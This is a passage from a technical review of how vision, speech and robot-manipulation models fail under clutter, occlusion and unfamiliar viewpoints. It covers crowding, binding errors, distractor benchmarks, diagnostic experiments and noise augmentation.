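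Adding clutter to the training images helped only narrowly. Volokitin and colleagues trained networks on digits with two identical flankers, one on each side at a distance of 120 pixels. When tested at that spacing, the networks recognised flanked digits better than isolated ones. At 240 pixels, their accuracy fell below that for isolated digits, although more distant flankers should interfere less. The researchers concluded that robustness to all clutter would require training on every possible configuration, which is infeasible. Their experiment does not support so strong a conclusion, because all the training flankers stood at a single distance, which the networks could come to depend on. Nobody tested whether training on several distances would carry over to those in between. In the bar-chart experiments, training on a spread of values did carry over to the values in between.

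Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi (2019), in *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks*, tested larger networks with methods closer to those of human experiments. The networks learned eight letters, always at the same place in the image, and flankers appeared only in the test. The simplest network identified 97 per cent of isolated letters but at most 35 per cent of those with a single flanker. In people, crowding usually stops when the flanker is farther from the target than half the target's distance from the centre of gaze, which would be about 29 pixels in these images. For the simplest network, the researchers extrapolated a limit of 218 pixels, almost the full width of the image. DenseNet-121, a much deeper network, was far less sensitive to flankers.

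In people, a black flanker interferes with a black target more than a white flanker does, and letter size hardly matters. Lonnqvist and colleagues found no consistent effect of colour in networks, but size affected some of them, in varying directions. People also often report the flanker instead of the target, whereas the larger networks named the flanker only 0.0125 percentage points more often than any other wrong letter. This small difference, and the finding that flankers usually did more harm when closer, suggest that the networks mix the letters together rather than letting them compete. However, the training may have favoured this result, because a network that only has to name a letter at one fixed position has little need to respond to whole letters elsewhere. A robot searching a table, by contrast, must consider every object on it.

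### Competition

Suppose the robot examines each object separately, so that no features mix. It still has to reject every distractor. If it mistakes any one of them for the mug with probability p, it rejects that one with probability 1 − p. If the mistakes are independent, it rejects all m distractors with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If the robot mistakes 2 per cent of distractors for the mug (p = 0.02), the chance of at least one false match is 10 per cent with 5 distractors, 30 per cent with 18 and 64 per cent with 50. A test that is 98 per cent reliable on single objects is therefore unreliable on a crowded table. To keep the chance of a false match below 1 per cent with 18 distractors, the robot could mistake only about one distractor in 1,800 for the mug. It could require stronger evidence before accepting an object as the mug, but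 then it would reject more real mugs.

Mistakes on different distractors are often not independent. Without independence, the chance of at least one mistake can lie anywhere from p to mp, which is 2 to 36 per cent for 18 distractors. If all 18 are identical bowls in the same light, the robot will probably accept all of them or none, so the chance stays near 2 per cent. It reaches 36 per cent only if no two mistakes ever happen together.

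Distractors also differ in how much they interfere. In *Effect of relative masker levels on speech recognition in two-talker maskers*, people listened to one voice while two others spoke. Replacing one of the two intelligible voices with an unintelligible one helped only marginally, which suggests that the voice most like the target causes most of the interference. Extra objects can even make a task easier. When people judge how two line segments are offset, adding more squares around the lines can greatly improve their performance. This effect is called uncrowding, and *MindSet* (2024) includes it in a set of psychological tests for neural networks. A single value of p cannot describe such cases, because the chance of a mistake about one object depends on what else is in the scene.

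### Matching features to objects

One reason for this dependence is the binding problem, the difficulty of tracking which features belong to which object. Suppose a system records only which features occur somewhere in an image. If the image contains red circles and one green circle, the green circle adds "green" to the record, so the system can detect it however many red circles there are. If the image contains red Ls and green Ts, the record already includes red, green, L and T. Adding a green L doesn't change the record, so the system cannot tell whether one is present. Psychologists call looking for the green circle a feature search and looking for the green L a conjunction search.

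*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on both tasks. These are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. Each image had between 4 and 50 distractors, and half also contained the target. In feature search, accuracy was perfect at every number of distractors. In conjunction search, it was about 90 per cent with five objects and fell substantially as the number rose. To fit these results, the false-match formula would need p = 0 for feature search and a positive p for conjunction search, so the number of distractors alone cannot predict the error.

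The gradual decline suggests that the models retain more than a list of features. Exact counts of each feature would solve the task, because there are as many red objects as Ls without the target and one more L with it. But a difference of one is harder to detect among fifty objects than among five. This is only one possible explanation, since the researchers could not examine the internal representations of these commercial models.

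Campbell and colleagues also asked the models to list every object in a scene. They counted the groups of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. Such a group can lead a model to report an object that combines features from different objects, here a yellow X. This error is called an illusory conjunction. Errors rose with the number of such groups as well as with the number of objects.

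Another experiment varied how many shapes the models had to keep apart at once, by showing pairs of coloured shapes either in one image or in separate images. Separating the pairs raised GPT-4V's accuracy at reporting all the features from 85 to 100 per cent, and GPT-4o's accuracy at judging how the two shapes in a pair were related from 88 to 98 per cent. The shapes were the same in both conditions, so poor evidence cannot explain the errors. Separate images may also have let the models devote more computation to each pair, which would help even without a binding problem.

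Binding errors are connected to the additive representations that make new combinations easy to learn. If a network adds up such vectors for all the objects in a scene, a red mug with a blue bowl gives

u(mug) + u(red) + u(bowl) + u(blue)

If a network sums the features of all the objects in a scene, a red mug with a blue bowl gives the same sum as a blue mug with a red bowl, so the network can't tell which object is red. Campbell and colleagues argue that binding errors, in which features are assigned to the wrong object, are a sign that vision-language models share features across objects. On this view, training a network to memorise each combination separately would reduce binding errors but weaken its ability to handle new combinations. Processing objects one at a time, or keeping a separate representation for each, could avoid this trade-off.

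### Why nobody can list the cluttered scenes

It may seem that training on every kind of cluttered table would solve all this. Suppose a kitchen contains sixty objects other than the mug, and five of them are on the table. The number of possible sets is

60! / (5! · 55!) = 5,461,512

If each object can occupy any one of 100 places on a table, five different objects can be arranged in 100 · 99 · 98 · 97 · 96 ways, or about nine billion. Multiplying this by the number of ways to choose the five objects gives about 49 quadrillion possible tables, all with the same lighting and camera position and with every object facing the same way.

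A system that can ignore what is irrelevant does not need the list. Its answer stays the same when one set of distractors replaces another, as long as the mug remains visible. It can do this by isolating each object and applying the same test to it. The test then has to work on 61 kinds of object, regardless of the number of sets. Learning the test still takes varied examples of each kind, but a new arrangement of familiar objects requires no new training.

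In a limited example of this, Volokitin and colleagues trained a multi-scale network only on isolated digits, and it recognised digits pasted into photographs of places as long as the digit was near the centre, where the network has its finest resolution. The plain network failed everywhere in the image. The multi-scale design has no mechanism for selecting where to centre its view, however, so something else would have to point it at the digit. Isolating objects also becomes difficult when they overlap. Even if the robot isolates every object perfectly, a test with a 2 per cent error rate still gives a false match on about one table in ten when each table holds five distractors.

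### Noise and distraction in vision-language models

If degraded evidence and competition are different mechanisms, a change to a system could affect its performance under one but not the other. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* by comparing ordinary VLMs with counterparts that had the same underlying architecture but further training to write out their reasoning before answering.

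To test for distraction, the researchers built Distract-Bench. They collected 800 questions about images, most of them requiring mathematics or other reasoning, and added true but irrelevant information to the images. In one puzzle, the solver must find the number a butterfly stands for in the equation 2005 − 205 = 1300 + butterfly. The altered image has 205 circled, with a note that it equals 200 + 5. The answer is still 500, but a careless solver might copy the highlighted number. People designed the first 100 distractors, GPT-5.5 wrote instructions for further ones, and an image generator drew them. Human checkers then removed any image in which the addition was false, relevant to the answer or otherwise unsuitable, leaving 506.

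To test how models handle degraded evidence, researchers applied 20 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and image compression, to almost 15,000 questions from eight existing benchmarks. The reasoning models behaved much like their base models. When a reasoning model and its base model had both answered the original question correctly, they were either both right or both wrong on the corrupted version 91.1 per cent of the time, on average. The base models kept only 1.9 percentage points more of their correct answers.

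Distraction separated them more clearly. The table gives accuracy on the 506 questions in per cent, with falls calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model | Original images | With distractors | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, base | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 |
| Five reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-VL | 71.9 to 83.4 | 61.3 to 75.3 | 8.1 to 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, base | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, reasoning version | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 |
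| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 69.2 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 3.6 |

Every reasoning version lost more under distraction than its base model. To rule out a difference between the sets of questions, Sun and colleagues also applied the corruptions to the same 506 images. On average, the reasoning models kept 0.3 points more of their correct answers than the base models under corruption, but 5.9 points fewer under distraction. Better reasoning on clean images had not made the models better at choosing which evidence to use.

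The contrast is less sharp in other respects. On the 506 images, paired models matched on which answers survived 84.5 per cent of the time under corruption and 82.3 per cent under distraction, which is nearly the same. Five of the six pairs share one base model, and one reasoning version, R1-OneVision, contributes much of the average gap. Without it, the gap under distraction is 4.2 points. For GPT-5, the fall amounts to 18 questions out of 506. Nor can the losses under corruption and distraction be compared in size, because the researchers chose how severe to make the corruptions and encouraged distractors that would lead to a plausible wrong answer, whereas ordinary clutter is not designed this way.

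The models' written answers give some evidence of how the distractors did harm. GPT-5 mentioned the distractor in 9.1 per cent of its correct answers and 53.4 per cent of its wrong ones. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, the figures were 32.2 and 67.7 per cent. Sun and colleagues infer that irrelevant details enter the reasoning and cause errors. This probably happens in some cases, but the difference could also arise because models mention more of what is in the image when a question is hard for them. About 11 per cent of GPT-5's answers were wrong and mentioned the distractor. That is three times its net fall in accuracy, so it may well have got many of those questions wrong without the distractor.

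### Steady noise and competing voices

Researchers have studied a similar contrast in speech for longer. Energetic masking occurs when a sound, such as a loud fan, physically interferes with the speech a listener is trying to follow. Informational masking is the additional difficulty when the other sound is itself speech. *The Interaction of Target and Masker Speech in Competing Speech Perception* (Fishero, Sereno and Jongman, 2025) describes an experiment by Brungart and Simpson in which listeners had to report the colour and number named by one voice while another voice named a different pair. Their mistakes usually matched the other voice's words. When the experimenters removed that pair from the possible answers, listeners did much better. They had evidently heard enough of the target but chosen the wrong voice, as in competition between objects.

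To separate the two effects, researchers often compare ordinary speech with the same speech played backwards. *The role of suprasegmental cues in perception of sentences with linguistic ambiguity* treats both sounds as equal in energetic masking, and so attributes any extra difficulty with ordinary speech to informational masking. *Noises on* cautions that this is a simplification, because the sounds differ in more than whether a listener can understand them. Natural speech has sudden onsets and slow decays, while reversed speech has slow onsets and sudden decays, and the auditory nerve responds differently to the two patterns.

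Bleeck (2026), in *In Silico Modeling of the RAMPHO Buffer*, looked for the same contrast in wav2vec 2.0, a neural network for speech recognition. For every 20 milliseconds of sound, the network assigns probabilities pᵢ to 31 characters, and Bleeck measured its uncertainty by the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when the network assigns all the probability to one character and about 5 when it assigns equal probability to all 31. With the target 20 dB louder than the interference, the average entropy was 0.11 in steady noise and 0.16 with a competing English speaker. When Bleeck scrambled the competing voice between 1 and 4 kilohertz, making it unintelligible, the entropy fell to the level for steady noise.

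At 0 dB, where target and interference are equally loud, the order reversed, with an entropy of 0.67 for the intelligible voice and 0.85 for the scrambled one. A natural voice has brief quiet moments in which the target can be heard, and scrambling fills them in. An intelligible voice can therefore interfere more than a scrambled one when the interference is faint, but less when it is loud.

This evidence comes from one network and one English narrative, and entropy does not measure errors. Entropy is low when the network confidently transcribes the wrong speaker, so it can miss the failure that makes competing speech difficult. Error rates are a more direct test. *A Speech-LLM Framework for Enrollment-Free Wake-Word-Guided Target-Speaker Recognition in Complex Noisy Scenarios* (2026) presents a recogniser that uses a device's wake phrase to identify whose commands to follow. With an air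 conditioner on standby and nobody else speaking, it got 0.18 per cent of characters wrong. At the highest fan setting, the rate was 5.14 per cent. With a competing voice, it was between 6.14 and 10.58 per cent, including 7.41 per cent with the fan on standby. The distances between speaker and device varied, and the test did not match the loudness of the fan and the voice, so these figures don't show that a voice does more harm than a fan of equal power.

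Zolkepli (2026), in *The Voice on the Line*, reports that a standard recogniser had a word error rate of 23.19 per cent on 265 real recordings of callers with a second voice nearby. Almost all of the errors were words that someone else had spoken, transcribed as the caller's. Noise suppression doesn't remove these words, because it keeps all speech. VoxLock, a filter that uses a sample of the caller's voice from the call to keep only that voice, reduced the error rate to 4.99 per cent, so the recordings must already have contained most of the evidence about the caller's words.

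However, removing competing signals can damage the target. Zolkepli trained another filter on longer calls so that it would keep suppressing a second voice that talks alone for some time. It did better than VoxLock on meetings and on most calls with other voices, but on clean calls with only the caller speaking, the error rate was 5.58 per cent, against 2.92 per cent with VoxLock. Learning to keep rejecting a voice when nobody else was talking had also made the filter more likely to reject the caller.

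## How can one tell which failure has occurred?

A missed mug looks the same in the robot's log whether the view was unfamiliar, a box hid the handle or the robot reached for a bowl. To find the cause, an engineer can change one part of the situation at a time. The simplest design tests familiar and unfamiliar views on both bare and crowded tables. The results show which condition is associated with the misses, and two interventions then help to explain them.

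### Crossing view and clutter

Suppose that, from head height, the robot finds the mug in 96 per cent of trials at a bare table and 72 per cent at a breakfast table. From a crouch, it succeeds in 48 per cent at the bare table and 30 per cent at the breakfast table. (All these figures are invented.) Crouching lowers the success rate by 48 percentage points at the bare table and 42 at the breakfast table. The average, 45 points, is the main effect of the view. The main effect of clutter, calculated the same way, is 21 points, so the unfamiliar view is the bigger problem for this robot.

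View and clutter interact if the harm from one depends on the presence of the other. To test for an interaction, the engineer has to decide how their effects would combine if they were independent. If the losses add, the robot should succeed in 96 − 48 − 24 = 24 per cent of trials when it crouches at the breakfast table. If each difficulty instead removes a fixed share of the successes, half for the crouch and a quarter for the breakfast, the robot should succeed in 96 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 36 per cent. The observed 30 per cent is better than the additive prediction but worse than the multiplicative one, so a claim that two difficulties make each other worse means little unless it comes with the rule used to combine them.

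The comparison is fair only if the mug stands in the same places and is equally visible in all four conditions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, did this kind of matching in a simulator. They tested seven vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They paired each disturbed run with an undisturbed run of the same task and random seed. Testing 22 disturbances at three strengths, on 40 tasks with five seeds, gave 13,200 disturbed runs per policy. On average, the policies kept 78 per cent of their undisturbed success when irrelevant objects stood in the scene, but only 33 per cent when something blocked part of the camera image. Both disturbances are forms of clutter, so an engineer who groups them together cannot tell which one caused the drop in success.

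### Removing distractors and adding examples

The breakfast table may be hard because the boxes and bowls hide the mug or compete with it, or because the training photographs included too few breakfasts. Crossing the conditions does not show which explanation is right. The engineer can test for interference by removing the boxes and bowls while leaving the mug and camera in place, and for a lack of data by training the robot on a few scenes like the failing ones. The table shows how both tests apply to three invented robots.

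| Success in per cent (invented figures) | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing scenes, unchanged | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Distractors moved clear of the mug | 32 | 38 | 84 |
| Distractors removed | 33 | 88 | 88 |
| Unchanged scenes, after training on 50 similar ones | 81 | 76 | 34 |
| Unchanged scenes, after training on 50 more ordinary ones | 31 | 33 | 30 |

Robot A sees the table from an unfamiliar height. Removing the objects hardly helps, while 50 training scenes from that height restore most of its success, so its main problem is coverage. Robot C fails because a box hides the handle. Moving the box is enough to fix this, and training does not help because the image doesn't show the handle. Robot B sees the whole mug but reaches for bowls. Removing the bowls helps, so clutter causes its failures, but training on similar scenes also helps, so much of the harm is excess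 risk that more examples can reduce. The last row is a control, because any extra training might improve a robot a little.

If removing the distractors restores success, they contributed to the failure, but perhaps only because they were unfamiliar. Replacing them with objects from the training set would test this. Removal must be done carefully, because erasing a bowl from the image can leave a smear unlike anything in training. If training with the distractors present restores success, the robot may have learned only one arrangement, as Volokitin and colleagues' networks did with flankers at a single spacing, so it should be tested on new arrangements. If training does not help, the necessary evidence may be missing, but 50 examples may also be too few, or the network may be unable to learn the rule.

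Testing a second policy can help to settle whether evidence is missing. At the strongest motion blur in the test by Chen and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT kept 2.2 per cent of its undisturbed success and π0.5 kept 0.5 per cent. TBD-VLA kept about 68 per cent, so it still completed about 65 per cent of its runs. If all three policies had the same camera images, missing evidence can explain failure in at most about 35 per cent of runs, and the other two policies' failures beyond that are excess risk.

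Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, developed the test of adding examples into a full curve. They used robot demonstrations that each varied one factor, such as table height, lighting or distractors. They took out all the demonstrations for a factor, put back n of them at a time, retrained the policy and measured its success in new scenes. To the results they fitted

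success(n) = 1 − a(n + m)ᵇ

where m is the number of other demonstrations, a is positive and b is negative. The slope estimates how much further data on that factor would help. In five simulated tasks, with 20 or 100 further demonstrations to allocate, the curves were a better guide than choosing the factor with the lowest success rate in nine of ten comparisons. At the larger budget, average success was 66.9 per cent against 58.5. Part of this advantage may come from spreading the budget, since the curves selected a pair of factors and the simpler rule only one. Still, a condition in which a robot does badly is not always one in which it most needs data.

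The formula approaches 100 per cent as n grows, which implies that enough examples would remove every failure. To detect a case like Robot C, it would need an extra constant for the failures that remain however many examples are added.

### Measuring unfamiliarity and clutter

If an engineer can list the factors of a scene, the distance to the nearest training condition measures how far the scene lies from coverage. Let cⱼ be the value of factor j in the new scene and cᵢⱼ its value in training scene i. Then

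d = minᵢ √( Σⱼ ((cⱼ − cᵢⱼ) / wⱼ)² )

where wⱼ sets the unit for factor j. Suppose one unit is 10 cm of camera height or 15° of camera angle. A view that is 30 cm lower than the nearest training view, and at an angle 60° different, then has d = √(3² + 4²) = 5. The result depends on the choice of units, and a unit of height may matter far more to the network than a unit of angle.

Zha and colleagues also built their curves from the similarity of embeddings, the vectors that the policy computes from its inputs, instead of from robot trials. These curves guided data collection almost as well. However, a network that has wrongly learned to ignore some feature will give similar embeddings to scenes that differ in that feature, so an unfamiliar scene can look familiar by this measure.

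Clutter is harder to quantify. A count of objects leaves out their size, their arrangement and their resemblance to the target. Feature congestion, a measure from research on human vision, captures how much colour, contrast and orientation vary across an image at several scales. *Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) introduces dual-view feature congestion, which combines the score for the robot's own view with the score for a view from above. The overhead view includes objects hidden from the robot behind others, and it reflects how much room the arm has to move.

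Neither score depends on which object is the target. Twenty white mugs on a white table would probably score low, although a robot looking for one particular mug would have to distinguish it from nineteen similar ones. A patterned tablecloth would score high with nothing on it. In the experiments by Rasouli and colleagues, simulated scenes generally scored higher than real ones, partly because the simulated backgrounds had more texture.

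### The seven axes of LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm carries out 40 tabletop tasks, and several policies complete more than 95 per cent of its trials. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied these tasks in seven ways: camera viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background texture, sensor noise and the layout of objects. They generated 14,000 variants, discarded those that all or most of their baseline policies could solve, and balanced the rest, which left 10,030. This filtering makes LIBERO-Plus harder than a random sample of the same changes.

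*StarVLA-α* (2026) describes the official protocol as zero-shot, meaning that a policy trains only on the standard LIBERO data and is then tested on the variants without adaptation. On the camera axis, the camera moves up to twice as far from the scene, shifts by 15° to 75° around it, or turns in place by 2° to 10°. Some researchers also train on LIBERO-Plus data, which changes what the score means. *MemoryVLA++* (2026) reports an average of 73.1 per cent for its policy under the zero-shot protocol and 82.7 per cent after such training. *Kairos* (2026) lists OpenVLA-OFT at 92.8 per cent on the camera axis, but Fei and colleagues obtained that score only by training it on other changed views, and its zero-shot score was 56.4 per cent.

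A policy can be strong on one axis and weak on another. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents w²VLA, a policy that receives a heat map of the target's location in the image. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world-action model, a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. *Flex-π* (2026) describes a broadly similar model. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of these three policies and two older ones. The policies were trained differently, so the table is best read along the rows.

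| Policy | Unchanged tasks | Camera | Starting position | Sensor noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w²VLA | 88.6 | 9.8 | 59.9 | 88.1 | 67.3 |
| *ΔWAM* | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 96.4 | 58.4 |
| *Flex-π* | 98.4 | 91.6 | 70.1 | 98.1 | 86.4 |
| X-VLA | 98.1 | 23.4 | 89.7 | 62.7 | 71.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 75.8 | 74.2 |

w²VLA lost 0.5 points under sensor noise and 78.8 under camera changes. Tsagkas and colleagues explain that the policy learned which arm movement goes with each place on the heat map, and that this correspondence holds only for the training camera. Some simulated objects did not look like their names (the "cream cheese" was a plain blue box), so the researchers took object locations from the simulator. Noise therefore had little chance to disturb localisation, and the small loss under noise is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Failure to locate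 the target is also an unlikely explanation for the 21.3 points that w²VLA lost under layout changes.

On LIBERO-Plus, ΔWAM copes well with new starting positions but poorly with changes of camera and layout. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which makes the same seven kinds of change to two-armed tasks, it had the best layout score of six policies, 91.3 per cent, but scored only 19.1 per cent on camera, so only its weakness with cameras appears on both benchmarks. Totals can hide such differences, and the total of 87.8 per cent that *ΔWAM* gives for LIBERO-Plus does not match its seven scores, which average 82.8 per cent when weighted by the number of tasks. A policy need not be weak on either camera or starting position. The policy in *One View, One Action* (2026) scored 78.4 per cent on camera and 81.2 per cent on starting position in the mode that needs less computation.

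These profiles do not cleanly separate coverage failures from clutter failures, because all seven axes are shifts from the training data. The layout axis also combines adding objects that the policy has never seen with moving the target. When Fei and colleagues tested these changes separately, adding objects reduced success only slightly for five policies, including π0 and UniVLA, while moving the target reduced it a great deal. A low layout score can therefore reflect poor training coverage of target positions.

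Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies can ignore distractors but have memorised where targets are. The second finding undermines the first, since a policy that reaches for a memorised place would pass the distractor test without recognising anything. Their other experiments also suggest memorisation. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the instruction named a different object in the scene, success fell nearly to zero, and the policies usually fetched the original object.

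The researchers also varied two axes at a time, with 2,000 trials of OpenVLA-OFT for each combination. Success was 71.75 per cent with a changed layout, 57.3 per cent with a changed camera and 35.95 per cent with both. If the score on unchanged tasks is taken as 97.1 per cent, the additive rule predicts 32.0 per cent for both changes together and the multiplicative rule predicts 42.3 per cent. Fei and colleagues report a negative interaction, but their statistic is negative exactly when success falls below the multiplicative prediction. Under the additive rule, the two changes together did slightly less harm than expected.

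Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, found that difficulties compounded little. Their real robot picked up the right object in 91.7 per cent of trials without changes, 80.6 per cent with new distractors, 52.8 per cent with a new table texture and 45.8 per cent with a new camera angle. With new distractors and a new texture together, it succeeded in 50.0 per cent, about as often as with the new texture alone. The two rules predict 41.7 and 46.4 per cent, but with a few dozen trials per condition, chance could account for either difference. In simulation, 16 of 21 pairs of changes gave a success rate within 6 per cent of that for the harder change alone. Whether difficulties compound thus seems to depend on the policy and the changes, so each system needs to be tested separately.

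### What clutter did in *Distracted Robot*

Rasouli and colleagues varied clutter and kept most other things constant. They used SIMPLER, a simulator whose results correlate closely with those of real robots, and six tasks such as lifting a can or putting a spoon on a towel. They added between 1 and 12 objects to each scene, chosen from a set of 61 household objects and placed at random but with a gap around the target. They discarded scenes in which the robot could see less than half of the target or had no way to grasp it. They sorted the rest by clutter score and sampled evenly from the whole range, which gave 6,000 scenes. They tested five policies on these scenes, but tested Octo and OpenVLA only on the tasks that matched their training data.

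| Policy | Success without added clutter (per cent) | Success with clutter (per cent) | Success with clutter and no collision (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | 17.3 | 11.7 | 1.1 |
| OpenVLA | 53.3 | 26.2 | 7.0 |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7 | 24.0 | 8.4 |
| π0 | 71.1 | 47.0 | 9.3 |
| CogACT | 74.3 | 48.0 | 10.2 |

Success generally fell as the clutter score rose. For π0 and CogACT, it dropped at first, held fairly steady over the middle of the range and dropped again at the end, while SpatialVLA's was lowest about halfway. Success also fell as the number of distractors rose to five, but changed little beyond that. If each distractor carried an independent risk of a false match, success should have kept falling. The mistakes may not have been independent, or the extra objects may have been too far from the target to matter.

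With occlusion, by contrast, success fell steeply until about 20 per cent of the target was hidden, then levelled off for most policies. A drinks can is usually still recognisable with a fifth of it hidden, so missing evidence probably does not explain most of the early fall. Another possible cause is obstruction, because an object that hides part of the target also tends to be in the arm's way. The study's separate averages for scenes with and without occlusion do not help distinguish these explanations. For π0, the two averages, 34.6 and 12.4 per cent, add up to the overall 47.0, so they must be shares of all scenes, not success rates within each group.

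The policies often failed in different scenes. Only about 45 per cent of CogACT's successes were in scenes that π0 also solved, and at least one of the three policies that attempted every task succeeded in about 67 per cent of all scenes. A scene that one policy can solve reliably must contain enough evidence to complete the task, although some of these successes may have been luck. The policies also failed at different stages. CogACT was better at reaching the target and π0 was better at grasping it, though π0 sometimes ended up more than half a metre from the target. In some scenes a robot picked up a screwdriver instead of a spoon.

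Recording the stage at which a robot fails helps to distinguish a perceptual error from a clumsy movement. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded three stages. On their original tasks, the gripper of a robot running a fine-tuned π0 came close to the right object in 99.0 per cent of runs, grasped it in 77.8 per cent and completed the task in 47.6 per cent. On tasks with distractors, the figures were 82.9, 61.1 and 25.2 per cent. Failure to approach the right object could therefore account for up to 16 of the 22 percentage points by which task completion fell, though the two sets of tasks differed in more than their distractors. When an orange stood near a carton of orange juice, all the policies tested often moved the wrong object.

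When Tsagkas and colleagues put three to five distractors in front of a real robot running the w²VLA policy, the policy's score fell by 16.6 points on familiar tasks. Its heat maps still marked the right object clearly, but the gripper missed it, sometimes closing in mid-air. Removing the distractors would help both this robot and one that picks up the wrong object, but only the robot that picks up the wrong object needs to get better at telling objects apart.

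### How far clutter is itself a coverage problem

Rasouli and colleagues repeated their test on a real robot arm with π0. They first fine-tuned the policy (trained it further for this robot) on 42 demonstrations of each of four skills. They then tested it in 216 scenes with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 distractors. None of the demonstrations included distractors, so every cluttered scene was outside the coverage of the fine-tuning data. Success again declined as clutter increased, and the robot sometimes confused the target with another object when only one distractor was present.

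The researchers then added 45 cluttered demonstrations of each skill, with objects and arrangements that differed from the test scenes. Success rose from 0.47 to 0.65, and success without a collision from 0.33 to 0.48. The collision rate fell from 0.38 to 0.27, and the grasp failure rate from 0.29 to 0.23. The extra demonstrations removed about a third of all failures but only a fifth of the grasp failures. This suggests that some of the harm from clutter came from a lack of cluttered examples, as for Robot B in the table of invented figures, and that grasping may need something other than more of these examples.

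The comparison has no equivalent of that table's last row. The new demonstrations more than doubled the amount of training data, so some of the gain may have come from practice at the skills rather than exposure to clutter. A control group with 45 more demonstrations at uncluttered tables would separate the two. The contrast with grasping is also uncertain, since the fall from 0.29 to 0.23 is about 13 scenes out of 216 and could be chance. Clutter also doesn't account for all the remaining failures, because the averages include 36 scenes without distractors.

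Rasouli and colleagues doubt that more data alone would solve the problem, because the gain was modest even with a limited range of distractors. But adding data once cannot show where improvement would stop. Measuring the success rate after training on 90, 180 and 360 cluttered demonstrations would show whether it levels off below the rate for clear tables. If it did, that would suggest the cause is occlusion, obstruction or a limit of the network.

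The simulations by Xie and colleagues give more support to collecting data. They measured the generalisation gap, which is the success rate in the training environments minus the rate after a change. When they increased the number of training environments from 5 to 100, the gap shrank from as much as 0.4 to less than 0.1 for every factor, including new distractors. Unfamiliar distractors therefore seem to be largely a coverage problem. But the gap does not measure any harm that distractors already do in the training environments.

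## What does data augmentation do for each?

Collecting new examples for every weakness of a robot is slow, because somebody has to label photographs or steer the arm through demonstrations. Data augmentation stretches the existing examples by training on altered copies of them. Each time the training procedure takes an example xᵢ with label yᵢ, a program draws a random transformation t, such as a small shift or a change of brightness, and gives the network t(xᵢ) instead. Over many steps, training therefore minimises

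(1/N) Σᵢ E_t[ℓ(yᵢ, f(t(xᵢ)))]

which is the loss averaged over the altered copies as well as over the N examples.

The method keeps the label the same, so it assumes that t does not change the right answer. Mirroring a photograph does not change whether it contains a mug, but it changes whether the mug is to the left of the plate. Cropping can remove the mug. If the robot has to report the mug's position in the image, the program must move the label along with the pixels.

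Augmentation with shifts, crops, rotations or rendered views can fill gaps in coverage by adding training examples where there were few or none. Augmentation can also teach a network to ignore something by varying it while keeping the label fixed. Noise, pasted objects, swapped backgrounds and blended images mostly serve this purpose. The two uses overlap, since noisy copies also extend coverage to noisy inputs. Augmentation can reduce only the excess risk, so it cannot help if a box hides the mug's handle.

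### What training with noise does

The effect of small random noise can be worked out exactly enough to show where it helps. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, did this for networks that learn by minimising squared error. Suppose the network has one output, and the program adds independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every pixel. Let the vector ε contain the noise. If it is small, then

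f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x) + ½ εᵀHε

The gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each pixel, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Now subtract y, square the result and average over the noise. Terms with a single factor of ε vanish because the noise has mean zero, and the average of εᵢεⱼ is σ² when i = j and zero otherwise. Keeping terms up to σ² gives

E[(f(x + ε) − y)²] ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖² + σ²(f(x) − y)∇²f(x)

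where ∇²f is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each pixel. This last, curvature term can be negative, so it looks like a strange thing to minimise. But averaged over the labels that occur with x, the factor f(x) − y becomes f(x) − E[y | x]. At the minimum this difference is itself of order σ², so the whole term is of order σ⁴ and drops out. (Bishop prints the curvature term with half this weight, a slip that does not affect the conclusion.) What remains is the clean loss plus a penalty on steep gradients.

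The handle from the earlier example, which brightens each of 16 pixels by δ, shows why the penalty is useful. If the training photographs contain no noise, a rule that checks one of those pixels and a rule that averages all 16 both separate mugs from tins perfectly. The single-pixel rule has a squared gradient 16 times as large, so adding noise in training favours the averaging rule. If the camera later adds noise with σ = δ, the single-pixel rule is wrong 31 per cent of the time and the averaging rule only 2.3 per cent, which is the Bayes error.

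Too much flattening does harm because it smooths away real differences between inputs that are small compared with the noise. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, describe the effect as a convolution, in which the network learns an average of the true function's values around each point, weighted by the noise distribution.

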